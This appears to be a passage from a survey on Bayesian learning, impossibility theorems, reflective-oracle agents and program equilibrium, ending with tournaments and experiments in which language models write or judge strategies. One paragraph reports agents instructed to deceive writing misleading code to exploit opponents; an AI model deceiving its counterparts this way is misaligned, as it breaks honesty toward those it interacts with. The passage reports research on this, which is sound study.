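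In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) describe the difficulty as circular. Alice's prior must give weight to Bob's strategy, but Bob's strategy depends on his beliefs about Alice's strategy, which depends on her prior.

Very simple classes can fail too. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider players in a game like Matching Pennies who each believe that the other tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Suppose a player starts with all biases equally likely and sees six heads and four tails. The player then predicts heads with probability 7/12, and is certain to choose the best reply to heads. When the player predicts that tails is more likely, it is certain to choose the other side. No coin with a fixed bias behaves like this, so each player's prior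 excludes what the other actually does.

### Nachbar's theorem

In papers from 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar proved that a wide range of classes must fail. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize the result, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions in the games it covers:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as exchanging two actions, produce another strategy in the class.
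- **Purity:** for some ε above 0, each randomizing strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there, which only takes actions that the original plays with probability above ε.
- **Consistency:** each player always has an ε-best response in the class, meaning one that earns within ε of the maximum.

The conflict is easiest to see for exact best responses in Matching Pennies. Let σ be player 1's best response. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions σ might take, so this strategy is also a best response. By symmetry, the class also contains the strategy for player 2 that always plays the opposite action. Player 1 learns to predict this opponent and so expects to lose every round, although flipping a fair coin would do better.

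The theorem covers repeated games in which no player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. The payoff a player can guarantee without randomizing must also be below the minimax value. In Matching Pennies, the guaranteed payoff is −1 and the minimax value is 0. The theorem doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is dominant, so the example with the strategies G_t doesn't contradict it.

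Some classes avoid the conflict even in Matching Pennies. One contains only the fair coin, which has no deterministic counterpart. Both players then have accurate beliefs, but only because they assume the equilibrium in their priors and so have nothing to learn.

### Matching Pennies with private tastes

Foster and Young's own theorem allows any prior and any method of learning from the observed actions. Instead, it makes players uncertain about each other's payoffs. In their example, A and B play Matching Pennies every day for small prizes:

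| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A plays tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. We first assume that both care only about today's payoff. If A's prediction leads A to play tails for certain, and B predicts this correctly, B will play heads for certain, so A's prediction was wrong. Every pair of definite actions has this problem, so both players can predict well only if they randomize.

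A rational player randomizes only when both actions have exactly the same expected value. Suppose B's experience so far leads B to predict heads from A with probability 0.127. Writing v for the value B puts on each outcome, B randomizes only if

0.127 v(buy cone) + 0.873 v(eat chips) = 0.127 v(drink coke) + 0.873 v(buy shake).

B's payoffs would satisfy this equation only by coincidence. Foster and Young assume that each player's payoffs are drawn once, before play begins, from a continuous distribution. After any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, so B can have made only finitely many predictions. Each prediction gives one equation, and the randomly drawn payoffs satisfy it with probability 0. So with probability 1, neither player is ever indifferent, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

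Patient players complicate the argument because they also consider how their current action affects later rounds. Foster and Young show that if both players learned to predict well, there would be arbitrarily long stretches in which both randomize in every round. Player 1 would then be indifferent between playing heads throughout such a stretch and playing tails throughout. When the stretch is long enough, raising both of Player 1's payoffs for heads by the same amount always makes heads more attractive, so at most one amount makes Player 1 indifferent. The probability of drawing that amount is again 0.

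The theorem applies to finite two-player zero-sum games in which every Nash equilibrium gives each action positive probability. Each payoff has a small random number added to it, and the players maximize their discounted payoffs exactly, with any discount factors below 1. If the range of the random numbers is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, some player never learns to predict and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts shrinks to zero. This definition allows occasional mistakes, but the player who fails to learn makes substantially wrong forecasts a positive fraction of the time. If the random numbers come from a normal distribution instead, the same failure has a positive probability in any finite game with any number of players.

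An outside observer might not notice that the players fail to predict each other's actions. In fictitious play, for example, each player assumes that the opponent will play each action as often as in the past, and responds optimally. Over time, the frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium, even though the players choose definite actions in each round.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that players maximize exactly. Let λ be the range of the random numbers that nature adds to payoffs of 1 and −1. Two players who always toss fair coins can predict each other's probabilities perfectly, and neither can gain more than λ/2 per round by switching. The theorem excludes them because they ignore a difference in payoffs that may be tiny.

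### Strategies that use a reflective oracle

For more than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, researchers knew only small classes with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues then proposed the class of all strategies that a program with access to a particular reflective oracle can play. This class contains every computable strategy and best responses to priors over the class itself.

Defining a prior starts with a list of all the programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle. Some of these programs never choose an action after certain histories, but the oracle supplies the missing probabilities, so each program on the list gives a complete strategy.

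Let π_n be the nth strategy, and π_n(h) the probability it gives to a player's actions in history h, taking the other players' actions as given. With positive weights w_n that add up to 1, a prior over the class predicts according to the mixture

ζ(h) = Σ_n w_n π_n(h).

If the weights are computable, a program with the oracle can calculate ζ's predictions to any precision and play ζ as a strategy, so ζ belongs to the class. ζ is also dominant, meaning that ζ(h) ≥ w_n π_n(h) for every n and h. This inequality prevents a Bayesian player from making bad predictions forever.

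Many priors in the theory of computation give more weight to simpler programs. Their weights may add up to less than 1, and a program may only be able to approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle this case with a program Q that refers to its own code. After history h, Q chooses action a with probability

Σ_n w_n π_n(h) π_n(a | h) / ζ(h),

where ζ is now the strategy the oracle assigns to Q itself. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, Q sometimes fails to choose, and the oracle distributes the remainder among the actions. Hence ζ(a | h) is at least the expression above. Multiplying by ζ(h) gives ζ(ha) ≥ Σ_n w_n π_n(ha), where ha is the history with a added, so ζ is dominant in this case too.

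A best response to ζ is also in the class. With discounting, a program with the oracle can approximate each action's value by looking far enough ahead. It then compares these values with a single query to the oracle, as Fallenstein and colleagues' agent does, and the answer also settles ties.

The argument against computable best responses fails here. An opponent can still run the player's program, but the oracle may give that run different random answers, so the opponent can't reliably do the opposite of what the player actually does.

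Every player can therefore use ζ to predict each opponent and play a best response from the class, and all the priors contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues conclude from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem that, in any known repeated game with computable payoffs, these players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε above 0. In Matching Pennies with δ close to 0, both end up playing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response and gains nothing by randomizing. The reflective-oracle class, however, may not contain these deterministic best responses.

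Convergence doesn't mean the players do well. By the folk theorem, patient players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have many equilibria, from permanent defection to permanent cooperation, and the convergence result doesn't determine which one they approach.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, also correct the first version, by Leike and colleagues. That version stated that convergence in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The theorem requires a class of strategies and separate beliefs about each opponent, but Leike and colleagues had built only a mixture over environments, where an environment is everything a player interacts with. The later paper supplies the missing parts and a proof, and removes the claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

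### How the results fit together

The oracle class avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating purity. One strategy in the class asks the oracle, in round t, whether the tth program on the list plays heads with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer indicates. If the tth program is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round t, so no deterministic strategy in the class always takes an action that this one might take. Wyeth and colleagues find that the class meets Nachbar's other conditions.

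They reply to Foster and Young that the theorem needs payoffs that can be any real number, while the oracle players' payoffs are computable. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a draw from a continuous distribution produces one with probability 0. Exact ties are also less of a coincidence in the oracle class. The oracle supplies probabilities for programs that never halt, which affect the exact values in the mixture and can make two actions equally good.

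Computable payoffs have probability 0 in Foster and Young's model, so the convergence theorem directly covers almost none of the model's games. But a player with other payoffs can round them to computable numbers and maximize those instead. An ε-Nash equilibrium of the rounded game is an (ε + 2r)-Nash equilibrium of the real one, where r is the largest rounding error. The two results therefore differ mainly over whether a player must respond to arbitrarily small differences in payoff.

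### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

A grain of truth isn't enough when players must also learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players in repeated Matching Pennies who don't know the game's rules or even that they have an opponent. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Player 1, who wins if the choices match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. Player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the time.

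Either player could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but neither tries. Each player's prior assigns high probability to environments where any departure from the current pattern leads to a payoff of 0 forever. If player 2 gives these environments a probability of 0.9, it expects an average payoff of at most 0.1 from departing and about 1/3 from continuing. Player 2 therefore never departs and never learns that the penalty doesn't exist. Both priors give the true environment positive probability, and both players correctly predict what happens as long as they keep to their patterns.

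If Player 2 knew the game, it would know that flipping a fair coin wins half the time against any opponent, so no belief about the opponent could justify settling for one third.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933, makes players explore more. The player draws one environment at random according to their current beliefs, acts as if it were the true one for a long stretch, and then draws again. In Leike and colleagues' version, each stretch is long enough that the payoffs after it carry only a small fraction of the weight of all payoffs from its start onward. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, a stretch lasts 44 rounds. The fraction shrinks over time, so the stretches get longer.

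In the example, player 2 would sometimes draw a world where departing from the pattern is safe. By acting on that draw, it would learn that no disaster follows and would then assign the disaster little probability. Players who use Thompson sampling over the environments computable with the oracle converge to equilibrium in any computable game, repeated or not. For every ε above 0, the probability that a player's strategy is an ε-best response approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior's weights must be computable and add up to 1, because otherwise the random draw might not return an environment.

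This guarantee compares a player's payoff only with what is still achievable. In an example from Loftin and Oliehoek, Alice chooses between two actions, and Bob's strategy rewards one of them with 2 per round. If she ever takes the other, Bob switches permanently to an action that gives her 1 per round whatever she does. Alice doesn't know which action Bob rewards, so her first move may be the wrong one. After a wrong move, every strategy is a best response, so Alice meets the convergence criterion even though she now gets only half of what she could have received.

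Loftin and Oliehoek also prove an impossibility result for partners who never punish permanently. Alice and Bob get 1 if they choose the same one of N actions and 0 otherwise, with N at least 3. Whenever Alice commits to an action for good, her long-run average is the same whatever happened before. Still, for any learning algorithm Alice uses, some strategy for Bob makes her average fall short of the best fixed action by nearly

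½((N − 2)/N)²,

or 0.32 for ten actions. Bob keeps increasing the time for which Alice must stick to an action before his behavior settles, so she never learns what the action is worth in the long run. This is compatible with convergence under Thompson sampling, which concerns discounted payoffs. A discounting player cares little about rewards that arrive only after an ever longer wait.

### Agents that predict themselves

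The same class of strategies can describe an agent that is uncertain about its own future actions. Ordinary planning compares all the ways the agent could act later, which quickly requires a lot of computation. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. AIXI is an idealized Bayesian agent whose prior covers a very large class of environments.

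Self-AIXI predicts its environment with ξ, a mixture over environments, and its own later actions with ζ, a mixture over strategies. It uses these predictions to calculate the expected discounted reward for each available action, then takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose Self-AIXI plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.9 and knows that its opponent is G_∞. Its self-model wrongly predicts that it will defect in the next round. Cooperating now is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, while defecting now is worth 3, so it cooperates. The same comparison favors cooperation in the next round. The agent keeps cooperating without ever having planned to, and its self-model gradually learns to predict cooperation.

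Catt and colleagues assume in their convergence results that ζ is a mixture over a class containing the agent's real strategy, but they didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective-oracle class works, since a program with the oracle can approximate the value of each action and use the oracle to compare them. They also correct the definition, which hadn't used the agent's latest action when predicting later ones. But convergence to AIXI's behavior also requires a technical condition about situations the agent doesn't normally reach, and nobody has shown that any pair of classes satisfies it.

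Self-AIXI models itself and its environment separately, so its current action gives it evidence about its own later actions but not about what an opponent is doing. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues do get evidence about the opponent from their own actions, which gives them a reason to cooperate with a copy in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that Self-AIXI lacks.

### Must all players share an oracle?

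The convergence theorems for several players assume that everyone consults the same reflective oracle. If player 2 used a different one, player 2's strategy might not be computable with player 1's oracle. Player 1's prior could then give that strategy no weight, so it would lack a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify.

The assumption of a shared oracle is most plausible for a single agent that uses the same oracle to predict its own behavior and its environment. The environment doesn't have to consult the oracle, as long as it belongs to the class of environments the agent considers. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might also share an oracle.

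Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so one could try to justify a shared oracle by having every player run the same algorithm to approximate it. But the players would have to agree on the algorithm and on how it lists its questions, much as two CliqueBots depend on their programmers choosing the same text. They would also have only provisional answers at any finite time, and the theorems don't guarantee that players who act on those answers converge.

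## Tournaments and experiments with submitted programs

A program equilibrium can exist even if neither people nor machines would write the programs in it. Evidence on what they do write comes from two amateur tournaments, a study of learning algorithms and several experiments with language models.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 AlexMennen, a member of the online forum LessWrong, ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between 21 programs that received each other's source code. The entrants wrote in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for one program to run another's code. Each program played every other program once and had 10 seconds to answer. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. A program therefore always scored lower by failing to answer than by defecting.

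According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest-scoring programs ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time, and the next two defected 50% of the time. An opponent can't reliably predict a random program's move by simulating it, because the simulated copy may cooperate when the real one defects.

Luck also mattered a great deal. Three programs that did nothing but cooperate scored 24, 26 and 28. When one participant replayed the tournament 100 times, two programs that mostly defected came out ahead:

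| Entrant | Original score | Average of 100 replays | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Defected in every match of the original run |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | Defected 80% of the time |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | Tossed a fair coin |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | Tossed a fair coin |

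Defection did well because few opponents punished it. One participant found that, of the programs that cooperated with selbram's, all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot too. The program that came last chose its action partly by checking the opponent's code for words such as "quine" and "eval". Another entrant had noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it anyway.

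Few entries resembled the programs in the theory. The closest was nshepperd's variation on PrudentBot, which crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code. Selbram meant to write a program that mimics its opponent, but added a check that excluded every opponent. Another participant mentioned a "mimicbot with small epsilon" in an unsubmitted plan, apparently the idea behind the ε-grounded FairBot that Oesterheld published five years later. CliqueBot would have done no better than DefectBot, because no program played against itself and the rules forbade entrants to copy each other's code.

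The tournament used the exact code and one-shot play that the theory assumes, with a default payoff replacing guaranteed halting. But the entrants were competing for the highest total, so they could benefit from lowering an opponent's payoff, which has no value in itself in a program game. Quinn's program waited nine seconds so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. The scores therefore show how hard it was to write a working conditional program for unknown opponents, and are not evidence against the cooperative equilibria.

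### The 2014 tournament

The following year's tournament, described in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, had rather different rules. Eleven programs, written in Haskell, played matches of 100 rounds. They couldn't read each other's code, but they could run the opponent on any history of play, within five seconds per round. A commenter objected that this wasn't program equilibrium, since simulation reveals much less than source code and rules out cliques. The organizer agreed that the tournament was "horribly misnamed".

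Choosing the history lets a program look ahead. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, cooperation normally unravels from the end. One participant described a program that avoids this:

- If either player has ever defected, defect.
- In round 98, run the opponent on histories in which both players keep cooperating. If it would defect in round 99 or 100, defect now.
- Otherwise, cooperate.

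Each program earned 3 points per round for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Against this program, an opponent that defects in round 98 gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each of the last two rounds. Planning to defect in round 100 also fails, because the program predicts this and defects from round 98 on. Two copies of the program cooperate throughout, and their simulations of each other end because the program runs no simulations in rounds 99 and 100.

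The organizer ran 1,000 elimination tournaments, in which the lower-scoring half of the field dropped out after each stage. In 963 of them, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied for first place by cooperating with each other. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. Pip, a program of almost 500 lines that sorted its opponents into types, defected against itself and never survived the first stage.

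The winners' cooperation doesn't show that simulation was necessary, since repetition alone lets players punish each other. DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

### Learning to use simulation

Instead of writing a simulating program, a player can start with a random one and adjust it by trial and error. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied programs with four adjustable probabilities. Player A's program predicts the opponent's action with probability p_A. It then cooperates with probability a_A if it has predicted cooperation and b_A if it has predicted defection. When it doesn't predict, it cooperates with probability c_A. If q_A and q_B are the players' overall probabilities of cooperating, then

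q_A = (1 − p_A)c_A + p_A(a_A q_B + b_A(1 − q_B)),

and likewise for q_B. Hutter caps p_A and p_B at 0.999, so the chain of predictions always ends. The ε-grounded FairBot is the case with p = 1 − ε, a = c = 1 and b = 0.

The players repeat a one-shot game and adjust their parameters after each round. A naive learner takes a small step in the direction that would raise its payoff if the opponent's parameters stayed the same. LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", takes the opponent's learning into account. Let θ_A and θ_B be the players' parameters and V_A and V_B their expected payoffs. LOLA takes a step that raises

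V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B)),

where ∇_B V_B is the direction in which the opponent would like to move and η is the assumed size of its step. Since that direction depends on θ_A, player A can favor parameters that lead the opponent to learn cooperation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 each for mutual cooperation and 10 each for mutual defection, a cooperative equilibrium exists for both naive and LOLA learners, but naive learners end up defecting. Even if they start close to two ε-grounded FairBots, cooperation begins to decay after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that nearly always reciprocates, cooperating without checking is slightly better than checking, because it avoids copying an accidental defection. Both learners therefore check less often, and defection starts to give a higher payoff. Two LOLA learners with η at three times the real step size reached the cooperative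 equilibrium, averaging 29.8 after 1,000 steps.

LOLA does worse in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. A learner with η = 3 averages 33 against one with η = 1, which averages 9.8. Two learners with η = 3 average only about 21. With a simplified version of the formula and a large η, both can end up going straight, because each predicts that the other will learn to swerve.

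These learners have more information about each other than most program games provide. Each knows the other's exact parameters and payoffs, and can calculate the outcome without running anything.

### Language models that write programs

In Hutter's experiments, the opponent reads the numbers that produce a player's behavior. For a language model, those numbers are its billions of weights. Experiments with language models have instead let the opponent read a short program that the model writes, which puts the model in the position of Tennenholtz's programmers. The opponent cannot read the model itself, which may write a different program next time.

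Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. Their benchmark, SPARC, has 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. For each one, the model must predict whether it will cooperate in all of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To find the correct answers, the researchers ran the strategies. They also tested versions of the code without comments or informative class names, and versions in which meaningless strings replaced nearly all names. The percentages of correct answers include:

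| Model | First released | Original code | Class names hidden | Nearly all names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning first | July 2025 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | April 2025 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1, answering at once | April 2025 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.0 |

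Accuracy barely fell without the strategies' names, so the models weren't just recognizing labels such as "tit for tat". They did worse on the 85 strategies that randomize, where the correct answer can depend on chance. But this task is easier than predicting an opponent in a program game. These strategies respond to the history of play, not to the opponent's code, so predicting them involves no circular reasoning. A submitted program could also find the answer as the researchers did, by running the strategy for ten rounds.

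In the second experiment, two agents based on Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received the opposing program's code as input. The agents then saw the results and each other's programs, and wrote new ones. They did this ten times per run, and there were ten runs for each pairing. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

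The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round of writing. In later rounds, the agents adapted to what they had seen, and their programs mostly responded to the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat. The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often, and were the only ones to write misleading code with any frequency, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

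The programs became more complicated in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and collect colored coins. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of their own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. One agent wrote a program that simulated a greedy opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the agents reach approximate program equilibria. They base this on a replicator model of a population of cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximizing agents. The payoff maximizers took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. The model compares only three sets of instructions, but a program equilibrium requires that no player could gain by submitting any other program.

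Two tit-for-tat programs fail that stricter test when the number of rounds is fixed, because a player gains by switching to a program that defects only in the last round. A program that analyzed its opponent's code could detect and punish this, but the agents had largely stopped writing programs that analyzed code. Their cooperation therefore depends more on repeated play than on programs being able to read each other's code.

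### Strategies written in prose

If a program sends the opponent's code to an AI system for a summary and acts on the answer, the program contributes little. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, therefore has players submit a short text describing their strategy instead of code. In each match, one player is the dictator and decides whether to share 60 equally or take it all. A language model reads both texts and works out which choice the dictator's strategy implies.

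An amount v has utility ln(1 + v), so sharing gives each player ln 31 ≈ 3.43, while taking gives the dictator ln 61 ≈ 4.11 and the other player 0. Each player is dictator once against every opponent, and the two matches together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, the taker gets 7.54 and the sharer gets 3.43.

Glass's tournament had nine strategies, which also played against themselves. Three of them came out on top:

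- **Mirror** (59.06 points) shares exactly when the other player would share with it.
- **Cooperation coalition** (59.01) shares with cooperative strategies, but takes from those that share unconditionally, since they support defectors.
- **Chivalry** (57.65) treats others as they would treat someone who always shares.

Always sharing scored 48.08, and always taking scored 40.43. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry take from each other because they treat unconditional sharers differently. If Chivalry shared with Cooperation coalition, the coalition would gain 3.43 points and overtake Mirror for first place.

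Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions in the tournament. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. So unlike CliqueBot, these strategies don't depend on exact wording, but they rely on judges interpreting them the same way.

When Mirror plays itself, "I cooperate if you do" is consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking, so the judge also has to decide which happens. This judge chose sharing, but a different one could make both copies take. Mirror's cooperation therefore rests on what Glass calls "a disposition of the arena", whereas FairBot's follows from Löb's theorem.

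Within this pool, two Mirrors are an equilibrium, since no other strategy gets more than 6.87 against Mirror. Two players who always take are also an equilibrium. The tournament doesn't show how conditional strategies would fare against texts designed to mislead the judge, because none of the nine strategies tries to do that.

### Public mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with several mechanisms that can support cooperation. The researchers didn't test visible source code, which they name as a subject for future work. The closest mechanism they tested is a public mediator, a published rule that acts for any player who delegates to it.

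Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If one player delegates, the other therefore gets 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. CliqueBot works the same way, except that it cooperates when the two programs' texts match. The models each proposed a mediator and then voted for one, so they didn't have to write the same text independently.

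The models were GPT-4o (May 2024), Qwen3-30B (July 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash (both December 2025), with Gemini tested both with and without reasoning. All had instructions to maximize their own points. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average payoffs were:

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
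|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners with visible records | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Public mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium 80 to 89% of the time. Most of the language models tested could therefore write a conditional rule that makes cooperation worthwhile, and would let that rule decide for them. However, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator.

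Without a mechanism, GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected. Models released since may choose actions and write programs differently.
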